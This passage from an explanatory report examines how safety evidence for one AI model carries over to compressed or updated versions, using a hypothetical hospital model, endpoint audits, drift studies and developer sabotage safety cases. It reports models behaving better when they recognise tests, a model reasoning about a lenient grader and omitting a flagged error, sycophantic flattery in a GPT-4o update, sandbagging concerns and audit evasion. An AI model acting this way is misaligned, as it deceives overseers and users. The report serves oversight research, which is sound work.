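However, equal perplexity did not mean equal scores on three language tests. Only one of nine comparisons between designs passed an equivalence test with a 2-point margin, and the design with the best perplexity did worst on two of the tests. All the models scored close to chance, so this is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that equal average loss means equal output.

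### Several explanations for one network

Even one network may not have a single correct explanation. Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is true. The networks were small enough to check every candidate explanation. They found that several parts of one network could each reproduce its behaviour, and that several incompatible algorithms could pass the swapping test on the same network.

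The swapping test needs a rule for locating each intermediate result in the activations. Denis Sutter and colleagues proved in the same year that, under fairly mild assumptions, a sufficiently complicated rule can match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, language models with random weights got perfect swapping scores even though they couldn't do the task.

One reply is to allow only simple rules, such as a single direction for each result, and to test them on inputs that weren't used to choose them. Simple rules are less able than complicated ones to carry out the algorithm themselves. This approach makes a false match harder to produce, but it assumes that networks store their results simply, which may not always be true.

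Méloux and colleagues discuss a more pragmatic reply, that an explanation needn't be unique if it predicts what the network does and how to change it. This is reasonable for a developer who wants to fix a known fault. It is less helpful to the hospital, which is interested in the student's mechanism because it can't test every case. Two explanations that fit every swap tried so far may still predict different outputs for an untested patient. Finding such a case and testing the student on it would settle which prediction is right, but the evidence would then come from the student's output.

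### Would an old probe still work?

Some safety tools read a model's activations directly. One such tool is a probe, a small classifier that learns to detect something in the activations, such as a harmful request or a likely error. If the large model's safety case relies on a probe, the hospital has to check whether the probe would also work on the student.

The probe itself probably won't transfer. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a number and adds up the results, so a probe built for 4,096 activations can't run on a student that has 2,048. A retrained copy may have the right number of activations, but their meanings will differ. Compressed and further-trained copies start from the reference's weights, so the old probe will run on them, though someone must check its accuracy and alarm threshold.

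The supplier can train a new probe if the student's activations still contain the signal. Carmichael tested whether they do in models from several families by training new probes to predict each model's error on each token. Much of what such a probe detects is just the model's confidence, which anyone can read from its output probabilities. Carmichael therefore measured the correlation between the probe's score and the model's error after controlling for confidence and the overall size of the activations. Across 14 models, these controls removed an average of 60% of the raw signal. A remaining correlation of 0.15 or less counts as no usable signal.

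| Model | Layers | Attention heads per layer | Remaining correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 16 | 8 | 0.25 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 32 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 24 | 0.09 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 32 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 32 | 0.09 |

Researchers trained the two Pythia models on the same data with nearly the same recipe. Early in training, both scored about 0.3. Both then got steadily better at predicting text, but the 1.4B model lost the signal, and more complicated probes didn't recover it. The 1.4B model ended up the better predictor, so a developer who chose on loss alone would have picked the model that is harder to monitor.

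Carmichael concludes that a model's architecture determines whether the signal survives, but the evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. Three Pythia runs lost the signal, and all three had 24 layers and 16 heads, so we can't tell which number mattered, if either did. The last two rows of the table have very different scores despite having the same number of layers and heads. The study used different seeds for the probes but not for the models, so it doesn't test whether the result holds across separate training runs, and Chang and colleagues showed how much those can differ.

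The practical loss may also be small. When the probe and a confidence check each flagged the most suspicious fifth of tokens, 14.9% of all GPT-2's errors were caught only by the probe. Random flagging in place of the probe would have given 13.0%. On Llama 3.2 3B, which had lost the signal, the probe's figure was still 11.6%. The probes did little better than chance on fluent falsehoods. The study covers only this one signal, in models of up to 32 billion weights, so it can't show whether other signals, such as signs of deception, survive in the same models.

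A probe can also keep working after the behaviour associated with it has gone. When Cao and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on harmless data, a linear probe could still pick out harmful requests in models that had become more willing to fulfil them. Finding the old signal in the student would therefore show that it distinguishes emergencies from other cases internally, but not that it refers the emergencies.

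### When a model recognises a test

Every comparison of outputs relies on both models behaving in tests as they do in use. This assumption can fail when a model recognizes that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Some models write in their reasoning that they might be in a test, but they may also represent this possibility internally without mentioning it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes an attempt to measure this effect by suppressing the internal representation. The researchers gave the model pairs of contrasting prompts and recorded the difference in its activations. One set of pairs contrasted an assistant being tested with one having an ordinary conversation. Another contrasted monitored outputs with unmonitored ones, and a third contrasted agents that behave differently when watched with agents that don't. Each set gave a vector,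 a direction in the activations that represents one aspect of evaluation awareness.

They first used the vectors as probes to compare staged test conversations with real coding sessions by Anthropic employees. If the two were indistinguishable, about half of the staged conversations would have scored no higher than the typical real session. For the most realistic tests, which Anthropic had built from real sessions, the figure was about 30%.

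The researchers then subtracted each vector from the model's activations at every layer while it went through 200 test scenarios. Opus 4.8 mentioned less often that it was being tested, and its misaligned behaviour increased moderately. It cooperated more with misuse, deceived more without being asked to, and left out important information more often. Behaviours that had been close to zero, such as seeking power, stayed rare. In the scenarios with the largest increases, the model often identified a problem in its reasoning but went ahead anyway or failed to mention it in its answer.

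Anthropic tentatively concludes that evaluation awareness may make the model slightly more honest and thorough. But changing a model's activations in any direction can disrupt it, so the researchers also subtracted control vectors with irrelevant meanings, such as the difference between a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. These controls also reduced mentions of testing and increased misaligned behaviour. Their effects were mostly smaller, but one control reduced the mentions about as much as the evaluation-awareness vectors did.

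This resembles Kaya's experiment with rounding errors, in which random changes of the same size also shifted refusals. Part of the increase in misbehaviour probably comes from disturbing the model in any way. Suppression also made the model's output worse in general, especially with the vector for monitoring. The experiment used an earlier snapshot of the model, simulated tools, and scenarios chosen partly because the model often mentioned being tested in them. It gives some reason to think Opus 4.8 behaves better when it recognises a test, but doesn't provide a reliable estimate of how much better.

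Even a modest effect can distort a comparison if the candidate recognises tests more often than the reference. The numbers here are invented:

| | Reference | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tests it recognises | 20% | 60% |
| Harmful answers when it recognises a test | 1% | 1% |
| Harmful answers otherwise | 5% | 6% |
| Harmful answers measured in testing | 4.2% | 3.0% |

The candidate looks 1.2 points better in tests but would be 1 point worse in use. Even if both models recognised 60% of tests, the measured gap would be 0.4 points instead of 1, so a candidate could pass with a half-point margin when its true gap was 1 point.

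Models from one developer differ in how well they can tell tests from real use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes results from AISI, which gave models a real record of use alongside a synthetic imitation and asked which was which. Opus 4.7 was right 72% of the time, Opus 4.8 86% and Opus 5 95%. Without being asked, Opus 5 mentioned that it might be in a test in only 9.8% of runs of AISI's main evaluation, but AISI warns that models may act on such a suspicion without mentioning it. Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this has had only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

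A developer who compares a new model with an old one should report both models' evaluation awareness next to their safety scores. Anthropic relied partly on such a comparison when it decided that Opus 4.8 didn't need a new risk report.

### What internal evidence can support

Internal evidence is most useful when an output has two possible explanations with different consequences. Anthropic's researchers asked Opus 4.8 to describe an image that wasn't there, and it made up a description. A feature for missing attachments was active while the model reasoned, which suggests that it had detected that the image was missing and answered anyway. The output alone could not distinguish this from a simple mistake. In other cases, a feature meaning "not legitimate" was active when the model dropped a correct claim because a user had objected. If a hospital's student model accepts a doctor's wrong dose,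 the hospital would want to know whether the model lacks the relevant medical knowledge or gives in despite having it, because more medical training might fix only the first problem.

A model can also reason about a grader without mentioning it. In one task, Opus 5 audited some expenses and noticed that two rules would count the same receipt twice. It wrote in its visible reasoning that it would note the overlap. At the same point, a tool that translates activations into short descriptions produced phrases about a lenient grader, though the prompt hadn't mentioned one. The final report counted the receipt twice without a note. The activations came from an early snapshot, and such translations can be wrong, so they are better for deciding which transcripts to read than for estimating how often something happens.

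In both cases, the internal evidence revealed a problem. Such evidence is much weaker for showing that there is no problem, or that two models are equivalent, because every method in use can miss a difference that matters. An internal match can't yet establish a claim that the case for deployment depends on by itself. It can support a claim that output tests have already established, for instance by making it more plausible that the student will also make good referrals in slightly unfamiliar cases.

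Suppose the supplier reports a CKA of 0.95 and concludes that the student refers patients for the same reasons as the large model. The hospital should ask how an unrelated medical model scores on the same cases. If it scores 0.93, the student's 0.95 is very little evidence for the supplier's claim. The hospital should also ask what happens to the student's referrals when someone replaces its internal representation of severity with a different one. If the supplier has run neither test, the hospital's only evidence is still its test cases.

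## What deployed model updates have shown

Developers have sometimes learned only after release what their test cases left out. Some incidents followed small updates that the developer expected to change little. In others, the answers got worse even though the weights stayed the same.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI used to update GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, without changing its name. On 25 April 2025 it finished rolling out a version that it expected to differ only subtly from the last one. The new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. One user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT replied with praise for "the clean burn of hunger", according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*

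OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes four kinds of check before the release:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests, mostly of harm by malicious users | No test measured sycophancy |
| Experts who talk to the model | Some said it "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
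| A trial with a small number of users (an A/B test) | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI released the update because of the trial, and later described this as "the wrong call".

The trial was probably a poor check on this fault. OpenAI had trained the new version partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The trial also counted these ratings, so a more flattering model could do well in both training and the trial. OpenAI thinks that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, combined to cause the problem. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

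Two days after the rollout, early use and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model before each conversation) that night. The next day it began a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to let problems with deception, reliability or personality block a release, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the user trial looks good. It also said it would test for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers, offer some updates to volunteers first, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. OpenAI hadn't proactively announced the April update, so a hospital that had built its assistant on ChatGPT would have had no notice of it.

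### Worse answers from unchanged weights

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip and holds them to "strict equivalence standards", a phrase that InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes. In August and early September 2025, three faults in this machinery made some answers worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) explains them:

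- From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer texts. A routine change in how Anthropic spread the load raised this to 16% at the peak on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had much worse luck than others.
- From 25 August, misconfigured servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, such as Thai characters in an English answer.
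- Also from late August, a fault in a compiler, which translates programs into instructions for a chip, sometimes removed the most probable next token from consideration. An earlier workaround had hidden this fault until engineers took it out, believing they had fixed the cause.

Anthropic's evaluations missed these faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The compiler fault was intermittent, so the same prompt could fail once and work the next time. The faults also overlapped and had different symptoms on different platforms. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that its privacy rules kept engineers from reading many of the conversations they needed, especially ones that users hadn't reported. In *Model output quality* (2025), its public record of the incident, Anthropic thanks users for their detailed reports. It has since made its evaluations more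 sensitive and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers.

Comparing two programs could not reveal some of these faults. For example, a tool like Emerge can check that both programs use the weights in the same way, but not that a request reaches the right server.

The software around a model can cause similar trouble. In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes to the product. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning. A bug made the assistant keep discarding its earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for over an hour. The company had also added an instruction to the system prompt to keep final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more.

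Weeks of tests had found nothing wrong with that line. When Anthropic later removed lines one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop. InfoQ (2026) reports that staff had been using different builds of the program from customers. It also describes Stella Laurenzo's independent audit of 6,852 session files, which found that Claude had moved from researching a problem first towards editing straight away.

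Anyone who used the same models directly through Anthropic's API, the interface that other companies' software connects to, was unaffected. The hospital's safety case therefore has to cover the system prompt, the settings and the surrounding program as well as the model's name.

### Is this the model it claims to be?

Several companies may offer the same published model, each through its own endpoint, an address to which customers send their prompts. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, worked out how a customer can check an endpoint without seeing its weights:

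1. Choose a set of prompts, and collect several answers to each from the endpoint and from a trusted copy of the model.
2. Compare pairs of answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same character.
3. Calculate the distance between the two sets, called the maximum mean discrepancy: average similarity within the reference's answers + average similarity within the endpoint's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two.
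4. Repeat the calculation with two sets that both come from the reference. If the endpoint's distance is larger than nearly all of these, conclude that it serves something different.

As an invented example, suppose two answers from the reference match at 6% of positions, two from the endpoint match at 7%, and one from each match at 5%. The distance between the two sources is 0.06 + 0.07 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.03. The distance would be about zero if the sources were the same. In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting that someone had compressed a model or added a hidden watermark to its text.

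Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints from nine companies in the summer of 2024 that claimed to serve one of four Llama models. They compared each endpoint with two references, Meta's published weights at full precision and at 16 bits, and flagged it only if it differed from both. They flagged 11, including Perplexity's endpoints for all four models and Amazon Bedrock's for three. One Perplexity endpoint differed from the Llama model it claimed to serve about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

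A flagged endpoint isn't necessarily a worse one. On a coding test, larger distances went with larger gaps in accuracy, but only moderately. Nor does a pass establish equivalence. Together AI openly said that it compressed its models, and all its endpoints passed. (Percy Liang is a co-founder of Together AI. The paper says that no provider saw the results before publication.)

*API-TAIL* (2026) objects to comparing an endpoint with a single reference set-up, because an honest provider may choose a different temperature or default system prompt. The objection matters less for the hospital than for someone trying to catch cheating, because a changed system prompt can alter referrals just as a changed model can.

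Newer audits look for providers that send only some requests to a cheaper model, which *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls dilution. If a provider swaps 5% of requests, only about 12 answers in an audit of 250 will come from the substitute. *DiFR* (2025) describes a stricter check for auditors who have the weights and share the provider's random seed. It works because an honest provider's output can vary very little once the seed is fixed.

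Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, test endpoints for any change to the model, using prompts on which two next tokens are almost exactly tied. An unchanged model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other, even at temperature 0. After almost any change to the weights, the model gives the same one every time. The researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One provider's public log confirmed a change: the provider had begun sending requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different model with 14 billion. Hourly checks would cost about 50 cents per endpoint a year.

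*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) showed that a similar test can detect a single step of fine-tuning where a provider reveals token probabilities. Such a small step may well be harmless, so an alarm is a reason for the hospital to rerun its safety tests, but it doesn't predict the results.

Some developers now check the companies that serve their models. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* compares each provider's answers to 4,000 requests with those of Moonshot's own service, to check whether the model calls software tools at the right times and in the right format. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports widespread differences between Moonshot's service and others, and says that wrong sampling settings caused many of the odd scores. Moonshot's newer set of six tests includes a mathematics exam with very long answers, because short answers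 may not reveal faults in memory handling and compression. Moonshot also gives providers early access to test models so they can find faults before customers do.

### Drift under one name

These findings create a problem for the hospital because its large model runs on someone else's computers. If that model changes, the hospital will be comparing its student with a model the specialists never reviewed.

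*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under one API name. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The provider can point that name at a newer version, so customers could have expected some change. But models with fixed names may change too. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports drift in a model with a supposedly fixed identifier, and two veterinary questions began to draw refusals in the same period.

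*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) ran the same experiment on a dated version of GPT-4o in May and June 2026. The effect under study appeared in all eight May runs and in none of the eight June runs. The paper calls a silent update the only plausible explanation. Given Anthropic's faults of 2025, another plausible explanation is that the weights stayed the same and something in the serving changed. A customer can't tell from outside which of these happened.

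If the hospital saved the large model's answers from the time of the review, it can detect such drift by regularly repeating the same questions.

### Drift between versions

When a provider does announce a new version, the change can be much larger. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, asked twenty models to review papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference, before the conference made its decisions. The table shows how often each version of Claude Opus rated papers from one small sample worth accepting.

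| Reviewer | Rated worth accepting |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 82% |
| Opus 4.7 | 46% |
| Opus 4.8 | 54% |
| Opus 5 | 17% |
| Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | 12% |
| Human reviewers | 31% |

The share fell by 52 percentage points between an earlier and a later version of Opus on 183 randomly drawn papers, and by 53 points between two versions of Gemini on 60 papers. Chance can't explain these drops, since running one version twice moved at most five of about two dozen papers across the threshold. Opus 4.6 and 5.5 still differed by 79 points when told that about 30% of submissions are accepted.

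The two versions still ranked papers fairly similarly, with a correlation of 0.73. In Axtell and colleagues' terms, they are close to relational equivalence but far from distributional equivalence. The upgrade might make little difference to a conference that used the ranking, but a conference that accepted every paper above a fixed score would reject most of the papers it accepted before. The hospital would have the same problem if it called a specialist whenever a model rated a case's urgency at 3 out of 4. Guo concludes that people must check any such threshold against human decisions for each version.

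Adjusting the threshold would not restore the earlier version's behavior, however, because the content of the reviews had changed too. Guo removed the scores from the written reviews and had both versions rate the text alone. Replacing the earlier version's critiques with the later version's lowered the accept share by 35 points.

A new model version can also fail because of a setting outside the model, such as an output limit. *IatroBench* (2026) gave models clinical questions framed as coming from either a layperson or a physician. GPT-4o gave worse answers to the layperson, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 gave worse answers to the physician because they returned many empty answers, nearly all of which had used up the 2,048-token output limit. The comparison was exploratory and too small to show a trend, but a hospital that kept its old output limit after an update could have the same problem.

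### What observation in service adds

Only real use shows what people ask a model and in what circumstances. Few testers would think to leave a programming session idle for an hour and then resume it, but Claude Code's users did so routinely. Use also shows how people adapt. Anthropic's tests had suggested that faster answers justified less reasoning. Its users disagreed, yet most kept the new default even after the company added reminders that they could change it.

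Heavy use makes rare failures easier to detect. If the hospital's doctors ask 1,000 questions a day, a month without a reported failure rules out a failure rate above about 1 in 10,000, provided that doctors notice and report every failure. If they notice and report only one failure in twenty, the same month rules out only rates above about 1 in 500. Doctors who follow a wrong dose without realising it won't report it, and people who enjoy flattery may give it a thumbs-up.

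Such evidence also comes late. OpenAI's fault took two days to find, even though it visibly affected many conversations. Anthropic's routing fault at first affected fewer than 1% of requests and lasted about a month. Feedback also varies for other reasons, and Anthropic at first had difficulty distinguishing the complaints about Claude Code from this usual variation.

### What staged release and monitoring can replace

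In a staged release, the hospital would give the student to a few doctors first and to more of them only if the results were good. Assigning questions to the two models at random would address the confounding, because both would get questions about the same group of patients during the same week. Random assignment wouldn't correct a bad measure, as OpenAI's trial showed.

For the appointment letters, this could replace most of the testing before release. Errors are frequent enough to count, the clerk sees them, and the hospital can correct them before anyone misses an appointment.

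The pilot can't do the same for emergencies. If the hospital sends the student a tenth of its 5,000 emergencies a year, the pilot would need almost four years to collect even the 1,900 or so cases that a 2-point margin requires when both models answer every case. Any extra missed emergencies in that time would harm real patients. The hospital therefore needs to test referrals on past cases before release. The pilot can then check that test's assumptions, such as that real questions resemble the test cases and that doctors still read the advice critically.

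Monitoring can replace earlier evidence only if someone can act on it. The hospital has to decide beforehand what result would make it withdraw the student, and it has to keep the large model available. OpenAI could undo its update in a day because it still had the previous version.

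## How developers extend a safety argument to a new model

A supplier that updates the hospital's student model every few months can't ask specialists to repeat the whole safety review each time. Large AI developers have the same problem. One solution is to keep most of the old safety argument, list what it depends on, and check whether the new model changes anything on the list.

### Reassessing only what changed

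Engineers at the University of York proposed a version of this method for cars, drones and other autonomous systems. They had already developed AMLAS, a process for building a safety case for a machine learning component. Its six stages cover scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Anyone who retrained the component was expected to repeat all six. In *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023) wanted the work to be proportionate to the change. They took the idea from transfer learning, in which developers freeze most of a network and retrain only some of its layers. In transfer assurance, engineers likewise keep parts of the safety case unchanged and reassess the rest.

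The process has three stages:

1. Engineers build the component and its safety case, then go through the case's assumptions and create monitors that detect when one of them stops being true.
2. When a monitor raises an alarm, or a developer wants to change the model, engineers work out which parts of the case are affected. They may decide to update the model, the case or both, or to restrict how people use the system.
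3. If the model needs retraining, they choose a way of doing it that leaves as much of the case as possible intact. They then redo the affected parts of AMLAS and update the monitors.

If a speech recogniser was trained only on adult voices, its safety case holds only for adults, so it needs a monitor that detects other speakers. In another example, an object classifier's accuracy of 0.87 is acceptable because the system encounters the object only about once every ten hours. A monitor counts how often the classifier reports that object and raises an alarm if the rate changes.

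Monitoring whether a model's outputs are correct is harder, because nobody supplies the right answers during use. Picardi and colleagues suggest using context instead. If the model detects a 30 mph sign while GPS places the car on a British motorway, the detection is probably false. Engineers can also watch for events that tend to precede accidents, such as frequent emergency stops.

The hospital could derive monitors in the same way. If it tested the student only on questions about adults, it needs an alarm for questions about children. If the safety case relies on a pharmacist checking every dose, the hospital should record whether that happens. A rise in the number of doses the pharmacist corrects would be an early warning.

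The second stage relies on human judgment. If engineers want a classifier to recognise a new subclass of object, they have to justify the new data and labels. Picardi and colleagues think the engineers may not need to justify the old data or the frozen parts of the network again.

This saves effort only if engineers can tell what a change will affect, and the same paper acknowledges that developers may be unable to predict the effects of even small changes in the data. A model's behaviour can change even when some layers are frozen, because its answers also depend on the retrained layers. Picardi and colleagues did not yet have a strategy for repeating only part of the assurance work on a model that learns incrementally. A language model's refusals can weaken after a short run of harmless training, so developers need to recheck the old evidence about behaviour after an update, though the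 old evidence about data may still hold.

### Arguing that the new version is no worse

*Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies and assembles reusable safety-case templates. A developer can use them to argue in two ways that a system is at least as safe as its previous version. In a comparative argument, the developer measures both systems and shows that the new one is no worse on chosen aspects of safety. In a comparison-based argument, the developer reasons by analogy that the new system is safe because it resembles a safe one.

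Lee and colleagues illustrate the analogy with a diagnostic tool that has the same design and data checks as one hospitals have used safely for two years, but a new interface. They warn that such analogies weaken as the systems or their contexts diverge. Arguments from analogy and from a measured match work best together, since similarity gives some reason to expect the match to extend to untested cases. Only nine of the 112 studies explicitly made a comparative argument.

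One of their patterns, or worked combinations of claims and evidence, is for cases where nobody has an agreed set of right answers. The developer takes these steps:

- Choose a comparator, justify the choice, and show that both systems have the same task, data and context.
- Test how stable their answers are when someone rewords a question, how well they do safety-relevant tasks, and how they behave when people try to provoke failures.
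- Show that the new system is not worse by more than a set margin.

The hospital could follow most of this, but the pattern combines the results into a single index, which could hide an increase in missed emergencies.

Another pattern covers updates. Its main claim, that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U", rests on a formal procedure for making changes, monitoring results that stay within limits set in advance, a record of who approved the update, and a comparison that finds no statistically significant degradation.

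That comparison is weaker than the one in the first pattern because it doesn't establish non-inferiority. It also lets the developer compare each update only with the previous version, so small losses can add up.

### Anthropic's argument about Claude Opus 4

In its *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic (2025) set out a full safety argument for Claude Opus 4 and specified when that argument would cover other models. It concluded that Opus 4 posed a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk of sabotage, meaning autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report was a trial run, since Opus 4 hadn't reached the capability level at which Anthropic's policy would have required such an argument.

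Anthropic made three main claims about the model:

- It is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of autonomous work.
- When it takes on complex tasks, it can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next.

The argument also relies on monitoring and security within the company. Anthropic said the argument depends on all of its findings about capabilities and alignment, and on its safeguards. Two of the three main claims are about what the model can't do, so greater capability alone could undermine them.

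Some of the evidence came from an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Researchers inside and outside Anthropic had spent at least several person-years looking for signs that it had worrying goals, and had found no viable attempt at sabotage. Sonnet 3.7 had also behaved much the same in testing and in use. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that Opus 4, which it had trained in a similar way, wasn't faking good behavior during testing.

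Anthropic also used Sonnet 3.7 to run or score some of the tests of Opus 4. It trusted the older model mainly because people had spent dozens of hours reviewing its work, and partly because of its record in use. So the argument for Opus 4 depended partly on what Anthropic knew about Sonnet 3.7, and it assumed that the two models didn't differ too much. Anthropic judged the differences small enough, but removed its estimate of the increase in computing power from the public version.

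### What would put the argument in doubt

Anthropic warned that the argument "does not trivially extend to similar subsequent models", because alignment is very sensitive to the details of fine-tuning. It therefore listed thirteen claims that the argument depends on and gave examples of what would undermine each. The table paraphrases eight of them.

| Load-bearing claim | What would put it in doubt |
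|---|---|
| Anthropic has audited every model in wide use | It widely deploys a newly fine-tuned model |
| The audit would find dangerous goals | A study shows that a model with such goals could get past every part of the audit and still carry out sabotage |
| The tests would detect skills, such as deception, that could defeat the audit | With a new method, a model fails a sabotage test less than half as often as Opus 4, and the gain looks genuine |
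| The model has no new abilities that would defeat the audit | Reasoning improves by at least three months of early-2025 progress, or a competitive model does far more of its reasoning outside readable text |
| The model isn't suspiciously weak | Its scores on risky tasks peak early in fine-tuning and then slowly fall for no clear reason |
| Many forms of monitoring show what the model does | Fewer than 25 technical staff can see its behaviour somewhere that sabotage is possible |
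| People take part in critical safety work | Models do nearly all of some critical safety work, and no expert regularly reviews it closely enough |
| Progress is gradual | A model gets at least five times the reinforcement learning of the last covered model, or pretraining gains worth five times the compute |

The other five concern known dangerous goals, hidden weaknesses in software, theft of the model's weights, and heavy use by governments or rival developers.

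These events put the argument's coverage in doubt until someone investigates, but they don't automatically end it. After new fine-tuning, for example, Anthropic could repeat part of the audit and keep the argument if the findings were no more worrying than those for Opus 4. But it expected to revise and reapprove the whole report if reasoning improved by much more than three months' worth of progress.

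Small patches are exempt from the first row. A patch qualifies if it uses less than 5% of the compute that went into fine-tuning the original model and Anthropic doesn't expect it to change the model's alignment. The second condition matters more, because the amount of training is a poor guide to how much behaviour will change. But that condition relies on Anthropic's expectation rather than a test, and Anthropic itself says that small amounts of fine-tuning can significantly affect alignment.

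The limit on failure rates guards against tests that underestimate what models can do. Suppose Opus 4 failed a test 80% of the time, and better prompting then cut this to 35%. The model would be the same, but the evidence that it lacked the skill would be much weaker. Anthropic had said it wasn't highly confident that its testers had got the best possible performance out of Opus 4.

The three-month limit on progress counts from Opus 4, while the fivefold limit on reinforcement learning counts from the last covered model. Two successive models could therefore each have four times the reinforcement learning of the one before, or sixteen times in total, without either reaching the fivefold limit. The second model would probably still reach the three-month limit, because that limit always counts from Opus 4. However, Anthropic didn't specify a test for measuring three months of progress, so two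 reviewers could disagree about whether a model had reached it.

### Why one newer model was covered and two were not

Anthropic checked Claude Opus 4.1 against all thirteen claims and decided that the argument covered it. Before release, Anthropic had run a lightweight audit using its published tests of misaligned behaviour, one of its sabotage tests and an automated tool that probes a model's behaviour. It found no major new reason for concern. Anthropic expected the way it had built the model to leave the model's behaviour largely the same, so it considered this smaller audit enough to be about as confident in Opus 4.1 as it was in Opus 4.

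For six of the thirteen claims, Anthropic says only that the release changes nothing. This is reasonable where a claim is about the model's surroundings, such as whether governments rely heavily on it. Claims about the model itself depend more on the comparison between the two versions. Anthropic describes Opus 4.1 as a moderate improvement, but the public report omits some details of that comparison, so outsiders can't fully check it.

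Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were also released before Anthropic finalised the report in October 2025, but the argument didn't cover them. Sonnet 4.5 was more capable, and both models were more aware of being evaluated. Anthropic said that covering them would take at least minor revisions.

Haiku 4.5 is the more instructive of the two because Anthropic didn't cite greater capability as a reason for excluding it. Anthropic described both models as progress towards making more use of alignment training. But Haiku 4.5's greater evaluation awareness made a good audit result weaker evidence.

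If a model falls outside the argument, someone has to supply the missing part, but the model may still be safe. The report was a pilot, so its scope didn't determine which models Anthropic could release. A hospital that used a similar list to approve updates would have to decide whether to keep running the old version while it completed the argument.

Anthropic asked two groups to review the report: its own stress-testing team and METR, an outside organisation that assesses risks from AI models. Both could read the passages removed from the public version, and Anthropic asked them whether the removals were justified. It also gave METR further documents on the model's capabilities and training. Anthropic then edited the report in response, mainly to describe the existing situation more clearly rather than to add safeguards.

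### The same list with a new reference

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded that model. Anthropic (2026) explains that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had reached the level at which its policy required a safety argument, and that its assessments had become more subjective than it would like. Anthropic published a report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026. Two weeks later, it introduced a new policy of assessing all its models together at regular intervals.

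Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), the first under that policy, uses nearly the same list, with Opus 4.6 as the reference. It adds one claim and drops another, so there are still thirteen. The new claim is that a model has no abilities that would defeat the safeguards around it. Anthropic says a score above 60% on one sabotage test would clearly be a reason for concern. The dropped claim is that no other major AI developer uses Claude at scale. Anthropic expected some of those developers to use Opus 4.6 substantially, which may be why it dropped the claim.

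Anthropic can justifiably use Opus 4.6 as the new reference because it assessed that model in its own right. The hospital could also make a later release its reference if specialists fully reviewed it, but not after only a light comparison.

The February report also covers Anthropic's other models, which it believes pose similar or less risk than Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic, nearly all of them meet at least one of three conditions:

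- They did about as well in alignment audits and have similar or narrower uses.
- They are so much less capable that they would be of little concern even if they had dangerous goals.
- Their uses give them far fewer opportunities to cause catastrophic harm.

Only the first condition requires a model to behave like the reference. A much weaker model could behave quite differently and still meet the second. The second condition makes sense for an argument about catastrophic sabotage, but it wouldn't help the hospital, where a weak model can still give a fatal dose.

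Two lightly fine-tuned variants fit these conditions least well, so Anthropic tested them separately. One is a version of Opus 4.6 that refuses fewer requests, which Anthropic uses mainly to test for dangerous capabilities. The other is Claude Gov, a version of Sonnet 4.5 for classified government work.

| | Opus 4.6 with fewer refusals | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Intended change | Refuses almost nothing | Refuses less in classified government settings |
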